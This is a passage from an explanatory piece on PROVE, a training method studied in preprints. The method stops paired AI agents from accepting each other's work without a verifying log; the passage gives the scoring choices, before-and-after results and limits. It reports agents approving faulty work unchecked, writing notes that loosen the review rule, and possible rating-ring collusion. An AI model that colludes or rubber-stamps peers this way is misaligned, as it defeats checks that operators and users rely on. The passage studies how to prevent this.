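| No complete log | −1 | 0 |

Without the log, rejecting always scores higher, and with it, a correct verdict scores higher still. Agents therefore gain nothing from rejecting everything.

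Penalising the acceptance of faulty work would be less reliable. Suppose a right verdict earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1, and accepting faulty work loses a further λ. Rejecting without the log is then the better choice only if

λ > (4p − 2)/(1 − p),

where p is the chance that the partner's work is correct. The penalty has to exceed about 11 when p is 87% and 36 when p is 95%, so it would have to grow as agents improved.

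PROVE gives separate scores to the messages, the verdicts, the private notes and the agent's work on its own task. The score for the agent's own work matters because the same model both does the work and reviews it. After four rounds of training, a version without that score solved 80.8% of its tasks, compared with 86.7% for the full method.

Luo and colleagues trained Qwen3.6-27B on 192 games of six episodes, then tested it on ten new task sequences of ten episodes each:

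| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes in which both accepted without the log | 65.0% | 1.0% |
| Verdicts that accepted without the log | 72.5% | 5.5% |
| Own tasks solved | 87.0% | 86.5% |

The improvement lasted beyond the six episodes used in training, and it held in shorter tests with a reworded rule and with different message limits. The trained agents still received feedback that their rejections were wrong. After such feedback, they wrote a note loosening the rule 32% of the time, compared with 78% before training, and they rarely acted on these notes.

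When the platform allowed complete logs and the log had arrived, the trained agents accepted work about as often as before. They also rejected 70.4% of faulty work across both versions of the game, up from 25.0%. But in the version that allowed complete logs, they still accepted work without a complete log in a third of all their verdicts. In some of those cases, the log had arrived in a different format that the automatic check didn't recognise.

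Neither preprint tests groups larger than two, and PROVE trains only one model. PROVE also needs a rule that software can check, such as "accept only after receiving the log". A rating platform could require proof that a rater had opened the work, but a ring member could open it and approve it anyway. An operator can retrain only the models it controls, and on an open platform most agents belong to someone else.
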